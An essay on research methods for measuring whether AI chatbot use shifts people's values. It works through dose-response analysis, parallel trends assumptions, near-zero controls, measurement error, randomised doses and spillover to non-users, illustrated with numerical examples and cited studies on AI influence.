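If AI shifts people's values, heavier use should often produce larger shifts. Medical researchers have long used this reasoning. Callaway and colleagues recount that the smoking researcher Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1965 that the case against cigarettes was much stronger because lung cancer deaths rose steadily with the number smoked per day.

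For AI, such a pattern would count against explanations that apply equally to all users, such as a general openness to trying new technology. But heavier users may also be younger, and their values may be changing faster anyway.

AI could also change values without producing a steady rise. Suppose its effect on some score, in points, follows one of these patterns:

| Pattern | 1 hour a week | 5 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours minus 1 | 10 hours minus 5 |
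|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Saturation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversal | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | −3 |

The effect could have a threshold if occasional questions have no influence but regular personal advice does. It could saturate if people pick up a chatbot's outlook in their first few conversations. It could reverse if heavy users learn to recognise the chatbot's habits and start to resist them.

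In the saturation row, AI has moved everyone by 4 points, yet no comparison between users shows a difference. Finding no difference between heavier and lighter users therefore doesn't show that AI has no effect. But researchers can explain almost any result if they choose a pattern after seeing the data, so they should say in advance which pattern they expect. Hill thought the case against smoking would be weaker if more light smokers died than heavy smokers, unless someone could describe a more complex relationship that fitted.

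### Strong parallel trends

Ordinary parallel trends requires people with different doses to have the same average change without AI. In symbols, let Y₁ be a person's score before AI and Y₂(d) the later score the person would have with dose d. D is the person's actual dose, and E[… | D = d] means the average among people whose dose is d. The assumption is that

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = d] is the same for every d

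Callaway and colleagues prove that this isn't enough to make groups with different doses comparable, because the groups may respond differently to the same dose.

Suppose light users spend 1 hour a week with AI, and it shifts their average score by 2 points. Heavy users spend 5 hours, and it shifts theirs by 4. The apparent effect of each additional hour is

(4 − 2) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5 points

Now suppose we also knew how each group would have responded to the other dose:

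| | Shift at 1 hour | Shift at 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 2 (actual) | 3 |
| Heavy users | 3 | 4 (actual) |

Heavy users would have shifted by 3 points with only 1 hour. The gap between the groups therefore has two parts:

4 − 2 = (4 − 3) + (3 − 2)

The first part is the effect of the four additional hours on heavy users, which is 1 point, or 0.25 points per hour. The second part, also 1 point, is selection bias, which makes up half the apparent slope and arises because people who respond more strongly to AI have ended up using it more.

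The bias can also go the other way. If heavy users mostly check code and pay little attention to the chatbot's opinions, they might have shifted by only 1 point with 1 hour of use. The four additional hours would then have moved them by 3 points, or 0.75 per hour, so the slope of 0.5 would be too low.

When nobody is unexposed, researchers can't observe the shifts of 2 and 4 points directly. If everyone would have drifted up by 3 points without AI, the surveys will show rises of 5 and 7 points. The difference between the groups is still 2 points, but researchers can't tell from the data how much of each rise came from AI.

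To interpret the slope as an effect of the dose, researchers need an assumption that Callaway and colleagues call strong parallel trends. For any dose, it says that the people who actually had that dose changed as much on average as all users would have changed if everyone had had it:

E[Y₂(d) − Y₁(0) | D > 0] = E[Y₂(d) − Y₁(0) | D = d] for every dose d above zero

In the example, there are equal numbers of light and heavy users, and the drift is 3 points. Light users rose by 5 points, but the average rise would have been 5.5 if everyone had used AI for 1 hour, so the assumption fails.

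Surveys from before chatbots can't test the strong version of the assumption. Everyone's dose was zero then, so those surveys show whether the groups were changing at the same rate without AI, but not how they would respond to it. Callaway and colleagues think the strong version is implausible in many settings and don't recommend that researchers readily adopt it. They also observe that economists often state the ordinary version but interpret their results as if they had assumed the strong one.

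Data from the years when heavy users were still light users may show whether they respond differently to AI than other people do. Suppose everyone in the study used AI for an hour a week in 2023, and the scores of those who later became heavy users rose by 1 point more that year than the scores of the rest. Under ordinary parallel trends, that extra point reflects a different response to the same dose, and researchers could compare it with the later gap between the two groups. This evidence is imperfect because something else in 2023, such as a divorce, could have changed people's values and also led them to rely more on AI afterwards.

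### Using people with almost no exposure

Comparing heavy users with people whose dose is close to zero avoids much of this problem. A person who uses AI for two minutes a week has probably changed about as much as they would have without it, so people like this can stand in for the missing unexposed group. The ordinary parallel trends assumption is then enough to estimate AI's average effect on everyone else.

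De Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2022), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers*, developed this method for policies and technologies that reach everyone to different degrees. Their estimate is

effect per hour = (everyone's average change − change at a dose near zero) ÷ everyone's average dose

Suppose there are equal numbers of light and heavy users, as before, and a few people with almost no exposure. The average dose is about 3 hours and the average rise about 6 points. If people with almost no exposure rose by 3 points, the estimate is

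(6 − 3) ÷ 3 = 1 point per hour

This per-hour effect is twice the slope between light and heavy users, because the first hour has a larger effect than later ones. It is the average effect of people's actual use compared with no use, divided by their hours, so it doesn't predict the effect of another hour.

Few people have exactly zero exposure, so researchers fit a line to data from people below some cut-off, such as an hour a week, and use it to predict the change at zero exposure. A higher cut-off includes more people but also more exposure. De Chaisemartin and colleagues provide a rule for choosing the cut-off and a confidence interval that allows for the remaining bias.

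The method needs many units, which can be people or regions. In the paper's simulations, the true effect was 1.67, and the standard error fell from 1.23 with 100 units to 0.54 with 500. A survey might easily include thousands of people, but few countries have 500 regions with separate data on AI use.

Researchers also need to check whether anyone's dose is close enough to zero. De Chaisemartin and colleagues' test uses the two smallest doses in the data, a and b:

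T = a² ÷ (b² − a²)

At the usual 5% level, a T above 19 is evidence that the range of doses doesn't extend to zero. If the two lightest users use AI for 0.1 and 0.2 hours a week, T is 0.33, which gives no reason for concern. If they use it for 2 and 2.05 hours, T is 19.8, so the lightest users are probably too exposed to serve as near-zero controls.

Measuring AI exposure by weekly hours could make people look less exposed than they are. Someone who relied on a chatbot for two years and recently stopped has a current dose near zero, but their values may already have shifted, so the dose should include past use. People who barely use AI may also resemble those who refuse it, so their values may have been changing differently all along.

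### Testing for a straight line, and bounds when the test isn't enough

If each hour of AI use has the same average effect whatever people's dose, the average change in their values should rise in a straight line with their hours of use. De Chaisemartin and colleagues test whether it does. The test needs at least three different doses, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

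Suppose a third group uses AI for 3 hours a week and rises by 6 points. The three groups then lie exactly on a line:

| Hours a week | Observed rise | Rise without AI | Effect of AI | Effect per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 |

But the effect per hour isn't constant. If researchers extend the line to zero hours, it predicts a rise of 4.5 points without AI, but the true rise is 3. They would conclude that AI shifted heavy users by 2.5 points instead of 4. Including people with almost no exposure would reveal the mistake, because their rise of 3 points falls well below the line. So passing the test is reassuring only if the study includes people with close to zero exposure, and even then a small study may fail to detect that the relationship is curved.

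The method also assumes that everyone starts with the same dose. A first survey from before chatbots meets this condition. If researchers begin in 2026, people will already differ in how much they use AI. The slope may then be misleading if the effect of an hour of AI use changes over time, even when the data pass the straight-line test.

When nobody has a near-zero dose, researchers can calculate bounds by limiting how large the effect per hour could plausibly be. In the original example of light and heavy users, they might assume that AI raises scores by 0 to 2 points per hour. Light users' scores rose by 5 points with 1 hour of use, so they would have risen by 3 to 5 points without AI. Scores rose by 6 points on average across all users, so AI's average effect is between 1 and 3 points. Average use was 3 hours, so the effect is between 0.33 and 1 point per hour.

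When the lightest users determine the bounds, as they do here, the width of the range per hour is

(largest plausible effect − smallest plausible effect) × lowest dose ÷ average dose

which gives (2 − 0) × 1 ÷ 3 = 0.67. The range narrows as the lowest dose approaches zero.

The bounds can be too wide to be useful, as de Chaisemartin and colleagues found when they reanalyzed a study of Russian television. In 1996 Russia got NTV, then its only channel outside government control. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya had compared 1,938 areas by the share of people who could receive NTV. Their results implied that going from no access to full access raised the vote for the opposition party SPS by 6.65 percentage points. But at least 28% of people in every area could receive the channel, and four of the five outcomes, including the SPS vote, failed the straight-line test. When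 de Chaisemartin and colleagues allowed effects of up to 13 points in either direction, the bounds ran from −2.88 to 9.99 points, so NTV might have reduced the party's vote.

They also let the effect vary steadily with coverage. The SPS estimate changed little, to 5.11, but became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimate for Yabloko, another opposition party, rose from 1.84 to 12.78. If two-thirds of the people in every region eventually use chatbots, comparisons between regions could be just as inconclusive.

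### Level and response effects

When a study includes some people without exposure, researchers can estimate two quantities. The level effect is how much AI has changed its users compared with no AI. The response effect is how much more they would change with a larger dose. One can be large while the other is zero, as in the saturation pattern. Callaway and colleagues reanalysed the hospital data and found that the reform had raised the ratio of capital to labour by about 18%, but that at most doses, a slight increase in the dose seemed to lower the ratio a little.

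The standard regression has a single coefficient for the dose, which mixes the two effects. Yu (2026), in *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, shows exactly how:

coefficient = λ × R + (1 − λ) × L ÷ m

λ = V ÷ (V + ρ × m²)

R is the slope among users, and L is the difference in average change between users and non-users. The users' doses have mean m and variance V, and ρ is the share of non-users in the sample.

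In the running example, R is 0.5 points per hour, L is 3 points, m is 3 hours and V is 4. If half the sample doesn't use AI, λ is 4 ÷ 8.5, or 0.47, and the coefficient is 0.76. If only a tenth of the sample doesn't use AI, λ is 0.82 and the coefficient is 0.59. If everyone uses AI, the coefficient is 0.5.

A researcher who repeated the same study as non-users became scarcer could therefore report that the effect of an hour of AI use was shrinking, even if nobody's response had changed. When Callaway and colleagues dropped the unaffected hospitals from their data, their coefficient fell by 78%, although dropping those hospitals doesn't change how the others responded to different doses.

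Yu recommends reporting the two effects separately because they rest on different assumptions. The level effect requires that users and non-users would have followed parallel trends without AI. The response effect requires the same of light and heavy users, plus some limit on selection. Either requirement can hold when the other fails. In data on fracking and employment in US counties, Yu found that affected and unaffected counties were diverging before fracking began, but found no such divergence among counties with different doses. The usual regression would have relied mostly on the comparison between affected and unaffected counties.

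Yu limits selection by setting a maximum for how much the groups' responses to the same dose could differ per hour of use separating them. In the example, heavy users would have shifted by 1 point more than light users at the same dose, and the groups are 4 hours apart, so the true difference is 0.25 points per hour. If researchers allow for selection of up to that size in either direction, the effect of an additional hour is between 0.25 and 0.75 points. Before accounting for sampling error, the conclusion that more use causes a larger shift holds if the limit is below 0.5 points per hour. Researchers can't determine the right limit from earlier surveys, so it makes sense to report the range of effects for several limits.

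A government or company can rarely fix everyone's use at 5 hours a week, but it can make heavy use more or less common, for instance with reminders to take a break. It may therefore want to know the effect of shifting the whole distribution of doses, which Jetsupphasuk, Fang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Difference-in-differences with stochastic policy shifts of a continuous treatment*. One of their methods multiplies the weight of each dose d by exp(δ × d), where a positive δ makes larger doses more common, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

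If half of users spend 1 hour and half spend 5, setting δ to 0.275 raises the heavy share to about 75%, and the average shift would appear to rise from 3 points to 3.5. This comparison doesn't need an unexposed group, because drift that affects everyone cancels out. But it assumes strong parallel trends, at least among people with the same measured characteristics. The example violates that assumption, since light users who moved up to 5 hours would shift by 3 points, not 4. The true average would therefore be 3.25, not 3.5.

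### Random error in reported use

The calculations so far assume that researchers know each person's dose, but surveys and logs measure AI use imperfectly. Random error in the measured dose flattens the slope, because it spreads out the recorded hours without spreading out the changes in values.

Suppose half of the light users, who spend 1 hour a week, report 0 hours and half report 2. Half of the heavy users, who spend 5 hours, report 4 and half report 6. The shifts are still 2 and 4 points:

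| True hours | Reported hours | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |

The best-fitting line through the true hours has a slope of 0.5, but through the reported hours it has a slope of only 0.4. In general, if the errors are unrelated to people's true hours and to their values,

measured slope = true slope × variance of true hours ÷ (variance of true hours + variance of errors)

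Here the variance of true use is 4 and the variance of the errors is 1, so the estimated slope is 0.5 × 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.4. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 hours instead of 1, the estimated slope would be 0.25, half the true slope.

Researchers can correct for this if they have two measurements of each person's use whose errors are unrelated and about equally large. The correlation between the measurements then estimates the fraction in the formula. If the correlation is 0.5, a measured slope of 0.25 implies a true slope of 0.5. Two answers from the same person are a poor choice because someone who forgets about the AI tools at work will probably forget them both times, which makes the correlation too high and the correction too small. A survey answer and a usage log are less likely to share errors. If one is more accurate, researchers can use the log to predict the survey answer's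 errors, or use one measurement as an instrument for the other.

Systematic errors in reported hours can make the slope too steep. If everyone reports half their true hours, the groups seem to be 2 hours apart instead of 4, and the apparent effect per hour doubles. Neither correcting for selection nor using a larger sample will fix this.

Errors in measuring the dose also weaken the other methods. If some people who report almost no use actually use AI for hours, their values may have shifted too, and subtracting their change from that of heavier users removes part of AI's effect. Random error can also hide a threshold. If values shift only above 4 hours a week, people who report 4 hours will include some on each side of the threshold, so the data may show a gradual change instead of a jump.

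### Randomising the dose

If a lottery assigns people to use AI for either 1 or 5 hours a week, strong parallel trends holds because both groups have the same mix of people on average. With equal numbers of each kind of user from the running example, the 1-hour group would shift by an average of 2.5 points and the 5-hour group by 3.5. The difference is 1 point over four hours, or 0.25 points per hour, which is the true effect, while the estimate from observed doses was 0.5.

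Random assignment also helps with misreported use, because researchers can compare the groups by assigned dose. They still need to measure actual use, because if the 1-hour group averages 2 hours and the 5-hour group averages 4, the trial has compared doses only 2 hours apart.

A single slope can mislead even when doses are randomly assigned. Callaway and colleagues show that the standard regression gives most weight to responses near the average dose, so it may largely miss a large effect of the first hour or of very heavy use. Reporting the average shift at each dose avoids this problem.

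Choosing the doses involves a compromise. Widely spaced doses give a more precise slope, but doses in between are necessary to detect a bend. If the effect is proportional to hours, these designs estimate the slope equally precisely:

| Weekly hours, with equal groups | Variance of the dose | People needed | What the design can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 | 4 | 1,000 | The difference between two doses |
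| 1, 3 or 5 | 2.7 | 1,500 | Also whether the effect bends |
| 0, 1 or 5 | 4.7 | 860 | Also the effect of using AI at all |

The third design is the best of these if people will agree to go without AI. If they won't, the next best choice is to limit them to a few minutes of use a week. But 860 people are only enough to match the precision of the first design's slope. For an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 SD difference in outcomes between neighbouring doses, a trial needs about 6,300 people at each dose.

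The highest dose should be one that many people reach, since a trial of 40 hours a week would reveal little about a population that mostly uses AI for two hours. If researchers suspect that the effect saturates, they should set more of the doses at the low end, where the effect would still be growing.

Weekly hours may also be the wrong measure of exposure to vary. In Zhao and colleagues' withdrawal trial, account age predicted how much people's loneliness fell, but daily use did not. Five hours a week for one year is the same total as one hour a week for five years, but the two may affect people quite differently. A trial could separate the effects of weekly hours and duration by randomly assigning both the hours per week and the number of months.

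Increasing AI use among new or light users is better than reducing it among heavy users, whose values may not change back when they use AI less. A company could do this cheaply by randomly giving some new users a higher message limit than others and surveying both groups for several years. The higher limit would increase use only among people who want more messages than the lower limit allows, so the result would apply mainly to them.

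## AI influence that reaches the comparison group indirectly

Even when researchers limit someone's AI use to a few minutes a week, or to none, that person is still exposed to AI indirectly. They talk to people who use chatbots, read text that AI helped to write, and study or work in places that AI has changed. If this indirect exposure changes the comparison population's values, that change is a spillover, and the population no longer shows what would have happened without AI.

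*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) counts as spillover any effect of one person's treatment on another person's outcome, whatever the channel. For example, a user whose views have changed may persuade a friend. Spillover can also occur when AI has not changed any user's values, as when a user forwards an AI-written article that changes only the friend's views.

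### How AI reaches people who don't use it

The simplest way for AI to influence the comparison group indirectly is through conversations with people who use it. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people prepare for an online discussion of a social issue by talking to a chatbot. Depending on the group, the chatbot opposed their views, reinforced them or stayed balanced. Participants then discussed the same issue with a person. Those whose chatbot had opposed their views changed their opinions more, and those whose chatbot had reinforced their views used more agreeable expressions with the other person. So a chatbot can affect its users' opinions and how they talk to other people, but these results don't show that the users changed anyone else's mind.

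*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a healthcare trial in which some patients had access to a chatbot. To look for indirect effects, the researchers compared patients without access whose physicians also saw chatbot users with patients whose physicians saw none, and found no significant difference in any outcome. But the trial did not study values, and a physician's appointments with a few well-prepared patients are a much weaker influence than years of talking to a spouse who uses AI.

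AI-written text reaches many more people than any one user could talk to. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) use the term "passive exposure" for seeing AI output without helping to produce it or being told to engage with it. They asked more than 800 people to think of creative uses for objects such as a tyre, after showing them examples from earlier participants, from ChatGPT or from both. Each person's answer could become an example for the next. With many AI examples, the ideas became more varied as a set but no more creative individually, so indirect influence doesn't necessarily make people more alike. Because later participants in the AI groups also saw AI examples themselves, the experiment can't show how much influence people passed on to one another.

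The AI summaries above search results can also influence the people who read them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested this by showing 2,004 people mock search results on four debated topics. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but position made no such difference to support for policies.

Schools and employers can pass on AI's influence through decisions about other people. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment in which trainee teachers chose teaching plans, some of them with AI advice. They were less likely to follow misleading advice if they had made their own choice first. When a teacher follows such advice, the pupils get an AI-influenced lesson without using a chatbot themselves. AI tools may also change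 the wording of hiring memos and performance reviews. According to UChicago Data Science Institute's *Who gets hired, paid and liked*, this could gradually affect gender bias in the workplace.

Social norms are the hardest route to study, because researchers can't randomly assign a norm to individuals. If most people in an office answer emails within minutes because AI drafts their replies, a colleague who writes every reply without AI may come to think slow replies are rude, even without reading any argument for that view.

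### AI-favoured words in recorded speech

The largest body of evidence on AI's cultural influence concerns vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", much more than people did. When these words spread in writing, people may have just pasted them in, so *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines speech. Its updated version covers 824,634 podcast episodes, about 737,000 hours, that a classifier judged to be mostly unscripted.

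They compared words rather than groups of people. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the mix matched the favoured word's frequency over time before ChatGPT's release. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than its control predicted, with a 95% range of 22% to 63%. The estimate was about 30% for education and business podcasts and 9% for a general sample, while the word became slightly rarer in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose relative to their controls and eight fell. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates from before ChatGPT existed and found no such rise.

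The podcast data don't record who used ChatGPT. The speakers may have picked up the words from their own chatbots, from articles or from each other, so the study shows that AI changed unassisted speech but not that it changed the speech of non-users. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found more AI-style words in presentations at machine learning conferences, but many people there probably use AI themselves. Surveying podcast hosts about their own AI use would help separate direct from indirect influence.

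An experiment with 496 people shows that people can keep using an AI's words after they stop interacting with it. Participants played a picture-guessing game with an AI partner that used one of two possible words for a thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no AI present. They used their partner's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the AI's vocabulary.

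### Reading AI text compared with writing alongside AI

Whether indirect exposure matters for a comparison depends partly on whether reading AI text changes people as much as using AI does. Two sets of experiments from 2026 offer some evidence on this, but both measured opinions on particular issues soon after exposure.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, randomly assigned 1,912 people to read summaries of two events in US history, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some summaries came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the others with its default framing, a liberal framing or a conservative framing. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative)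 to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

Participants in this experiment read AI-written summaries but did not use a chatbot themselves, like students whose teacher hands out an AI-written page. This makes the study a good test of indirect exposure. The default summary moved opinions by 0.1 points (0.14 SD), although nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone.

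Shu and colleagues describe this difference of 0.1 points on a five-point scale as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which overstates it. The difference was also not statistically significant when liberals, moderates and conservatives were analysed separately. The researchers had picked events that few people know about. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that Karell expected no effect for famous events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. A short text may likewise fail to change values that people have held for decades.

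The other experiments, which compared reading with writing, extend Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). In that study, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed both the writers' own opinions and the opinions expressed in their texts, as rated by independent judges. Readers of those texts would therefore have been exposed to some of the AI's slant through a human author.

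The follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, added a group that read AI-generated arguments but received no autocomplete suggestions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing and could be accepted with the tab key. A third read a fixed list of AI-generated arguments for testing, then wrote unaided.

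On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group. The list had a weaker effect. In a second experiment, 1,097 people whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions shifted only among people with autocomplete, towards the AI's side, and warnings about the bias made no difference. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

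If this pattern holds for values, non-users who only read AI text will shift less than users, so comparing the two groups will still detect AI's effect on users but underestimate it. The experiments don't show how large the underestimate would be in ordinary life, because the researchers deliberately made the suggestions one-sided. The list also differed from autocomplete in more than interactivity. People saw the list once, before they started writing, while the autocomplete suggestions kept appearing and fitted what they were writing.

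About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too, so seeing suggestions may be enough to change opinions. This evidence is weaker than the main result because people who rejected every suggestion may have differed from the rest of the group to begin with.

### How spillover hides an effect

Suppose AI shifts users' average score on some value by 10 points and shifts non-users by 6 points through conversation, media and institutions. Comparing them gives

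10 − 6 = 4 points

If half the population uses AI, the average shift is 8 points, twice what the comparison shows. Following more people would only make the wrong answer more precise. (The 4 points may still be a good estimate of something narrower, namely what a person's own use adds in a society already full of AI.)

An experiment on school attendance in Philadelphia shows how large this error can be. Researchers posted letters to parents about how many days a child had missed. In *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference*, Basse and Feller (2017) studied 3,876 households with at least two eligible children. A lottery had picked about two-thirds of the households to receive letters, and then one child in each household for the letters to be about. Those children's siblings also attended more, with an improvement roughly 60% to 80% as large. Comparing the named children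 with their siblings would therefore have revealed only 20% to 40% of the letters' effect on the named children.

In theory the difference can vanish altogether. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models tilted the posts anyway, usually in the same direction as one another, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. Tsirtsis and colleagues then built a mathematical model of people who read each other's edited posts:

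post as others read it = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × AI's neutral point

reader's next opinion = λ × reader's starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the posts they read

Here m measures how faithfully the AI preserves an opinion, and λ measures how stubborn people are. Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and reads everyone else equally. Suppose also that m is 0.9, λ is 0.2 and the AI's neutral point is 100. A single AI edit moves an opinion of 50 to 55. Once opinions settle, everyone is at about 64, because each reader's shift also affects what that person writes next.

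If only half of the people let AI edit their posts, opinions settle at about 58 for users and non-users alike. In this model, editing changes what readers see but not the writer's own opinion, and everyone reads the same mix of posts. Comparing the two groups would therefore show no difference, even though AI had moved everyone by 8 points. The autocomplete experiments suggest that real writers also absorb some of the slant, in which case the comparison would show some difference.

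### When non-users react against AI

Spillover can also make the difference too large. If AI shifts users 4 points towards valuing efficiency, and non-users who dislike what they see shift 3 points the other way, the comparison gives

4 − (−3) = 7 points

Suppose a population has equal numbers of users and non-users, and AI raises the users' average score by 4 points and lowers the non-users' by 3. The overall average rises by only half a point. AI has caused the whole 7-point gap between the groups, but treating that gap as the effect on users overstates the effect by 3 points.

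A trial of cash grants in Kenya, which Aronow and colleagues describe, had this pattern. Researchers randomly chose villages and gave about $400 to half of the households in each. Three years later, households that had received money were consuming $235 a month, $47 more than their neighbours without grants, who were consuming $188. But households in villages without any grants were consuming $217, so the recipients were only $18 ahead of where they would probably have been. The other $29 of the gap came from their neighbours consuming less than households in villages without grants.

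The later history of "delve" suggests that people do react against AI. Its use peaked in mid-2024 and then dropped. In the last six months of Yakura and colleagues' data, it was 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. Newer models use the word much less, which could explain a return to the control level. A fall below that level looks more like avoidance, since by then "delve" had become a well-known sign of AI writing. Other words typical of AI writing, such as "boast" and "showcase", stayed above their controls.

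*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that trial participants who know they have been denied AI may become discouraged and make less effort, which exaggerates AI's benefit, or may try harder to keep up, which hides it. In a study of values, people without AI might come to care more about self-reliance because they were randomly denied AI's help.

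A difference of 4 points therefore fits several situations. Users may have shifted by 10 points and non-users by 6, users by 4 and non-users not at all, or each group by 2 points in opposite directions. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how non-users change when the amount of AI around them changes.

### Two-stage randomisation

Researchers can separate the effect of people's own AI use from the effect of their neighbours' use by randomizing twice. First they randomly assign each region a share of people who will use AI, such as 20% or 80%. Then they randomly choose those people within the region. If researchers randomize only whole schools or regions, they can measure only the combined effect on each group.

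Suppose a person's shift is

2 × own use + 5 × regional share

where own use is 1 for users and 0 for non-users. The shifts are then:

| Regional share | Non-users | Users | Difference | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 20% | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 100% | – | 7 | – | 7 |

Users and non-users differ by 2 points in both kinds of region, so no comparison within a region would suggest that anything larger was happening. The spillover becomes visible when researchers compare non-users in one kind of region with non-users in the other:

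(4 − 1) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 5 points

Adding the 2 points for a person's own use gives 7 points, the effect of moving from no use to universal use. Ordinary drift cancels out, as in other randomised comparisons.

The trial includes no region where nobody uses AI or where everybody does, so the 7-point estimate assumes that the effect stays linear beyond the observed shares. Suppose instead that culture shifts non-users by 4 points once a fifth of the region uses AI, but no further as use grows. Non-users in both kinds of region will have shifted by 4 points, so the trial will find no spillover and will put the total effect at 2 points instead of the true 6. Adding some regions at 0% and some at 50% would reveal the error. Aronow and colleagues make the same point about the Kenyan trial, which gave grants to half the households in a village and so can't directly show the effect of giving them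 to all.

The calculation also requires that people in one region don't influence people in another. This often fails, because people read national news and call relatives elsewhere. If 40% of the cultural influence on each person comes from the country as a whole, where an average of 50% use AI, then non-users in the two kinds of region shift by

5 × (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.50) = 1.6 points

5 × (0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50) = 3.4 points

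The estimated spillover falls from 5 points to 1.8 ÷ 0.6 = 3, and the total from 7 to 5.

Another assumption is that only the number of users in a region matters, not who they are. Basse and Feller make this assumption for siblings, which rules out a letter about the eldest child having a different effect from one about the youngest. The assumption is doubtful for AI, because a region where the teachers and the local newspaper's staff use chatbots may change more than one where the same number of retired people do. Random selection spreads such people evenly on average, but outside a trial people decide for themselves whether to use AI, and users often know each other. Even a good trial may therefore not predict the effects of voluntary adoption.

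The biggest practical obstacle is that researchers can't hold AI use at 20% in a country where half of adults already use it. They could offer free subscriptions to different shares of each region's residents, but this might only bring use to 50% in some regions and 60% in others. Non-users in the two sets of regions would then differ by 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 points. Researchers would have to multiply that difference by ten to estimate the full spillover, which would also multiply the sampling error by ten. As in other encouragement trials, they would have to compare people by the offers they received. The design suits a new kind of tool, or younger pupils who have barely started using chatbots. The design also needs many regions. Schools and small towns are more numerous, but more influence crosses their boundaries.

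If researchers test for spillover first and ignore it when the test finds nothing, the test result decides which analysis they run next. Yanagi (2026), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference*, points out that this can distort the results of that analysis, and provides tests that account for the choice. As with checks for parallel trends, reporting a range is safer than assuming that an undetected spillover is zero.

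### Influence common to every region

Some of AI's influence may reach every region equally. National newspapers, films, textbooks and laws all do, whoever in the region uses a chatbot. Suppose this adds 3 points to everyone's shift:

2 × own use + 5 × regional share + 3

Users still differ from non-users by 2 points, and non-users in 80% regions still differ from those in 20% regions by 3. The trial measures a total of 7 points when AI has caused 10. The missing 3 points cannot be distinguished from ordinary drift, and adding regions will not reveal them, because the comparison subtracts whatever all regions have in common.

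To detect this influence, researchers need a comparison that it hasn't reached. They could use earlier surveys or communities that keep AI out, though these have the weaknesses already described. Yakura and colleagues, who had no unexposed people either, compared words that chatbots favour with other words. A study of values could do the same with views. It could first test which views chatbots promote, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did for edited posts, and then check whether those views have gained more support since 2022 than other views that had followed the same trend until then.

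This would be harder with values than with words. Chatbots learn from human writing, so the views they promote may be ones that were already gaining ground. Views are also connected. If AI makes people care more about independence, their attachment to tradition may weaken even if no chatbot mentions tradition, which would then be a poor baseline.

### Checking how far AI has reached the comparison group

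Where two-stage randomisation isn't possible, researchers can still measure indirect exposure, for example by mapping people's contacts. Aronow and colleagues describe an anti-bullying trial in New Jersey in which researchers asked students whom they spent time with, then randomly chose schools and, within those schools, the students who would take part. They could then look for effects on students who weren't in the programme but had friends who were. In a values survey, researchers could ask non-users to name five people they often talk to and say whether each uses AI.

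If half of the population uses AI and people choose their friends without regard to it, the chance that at least one of five contacts is a user is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

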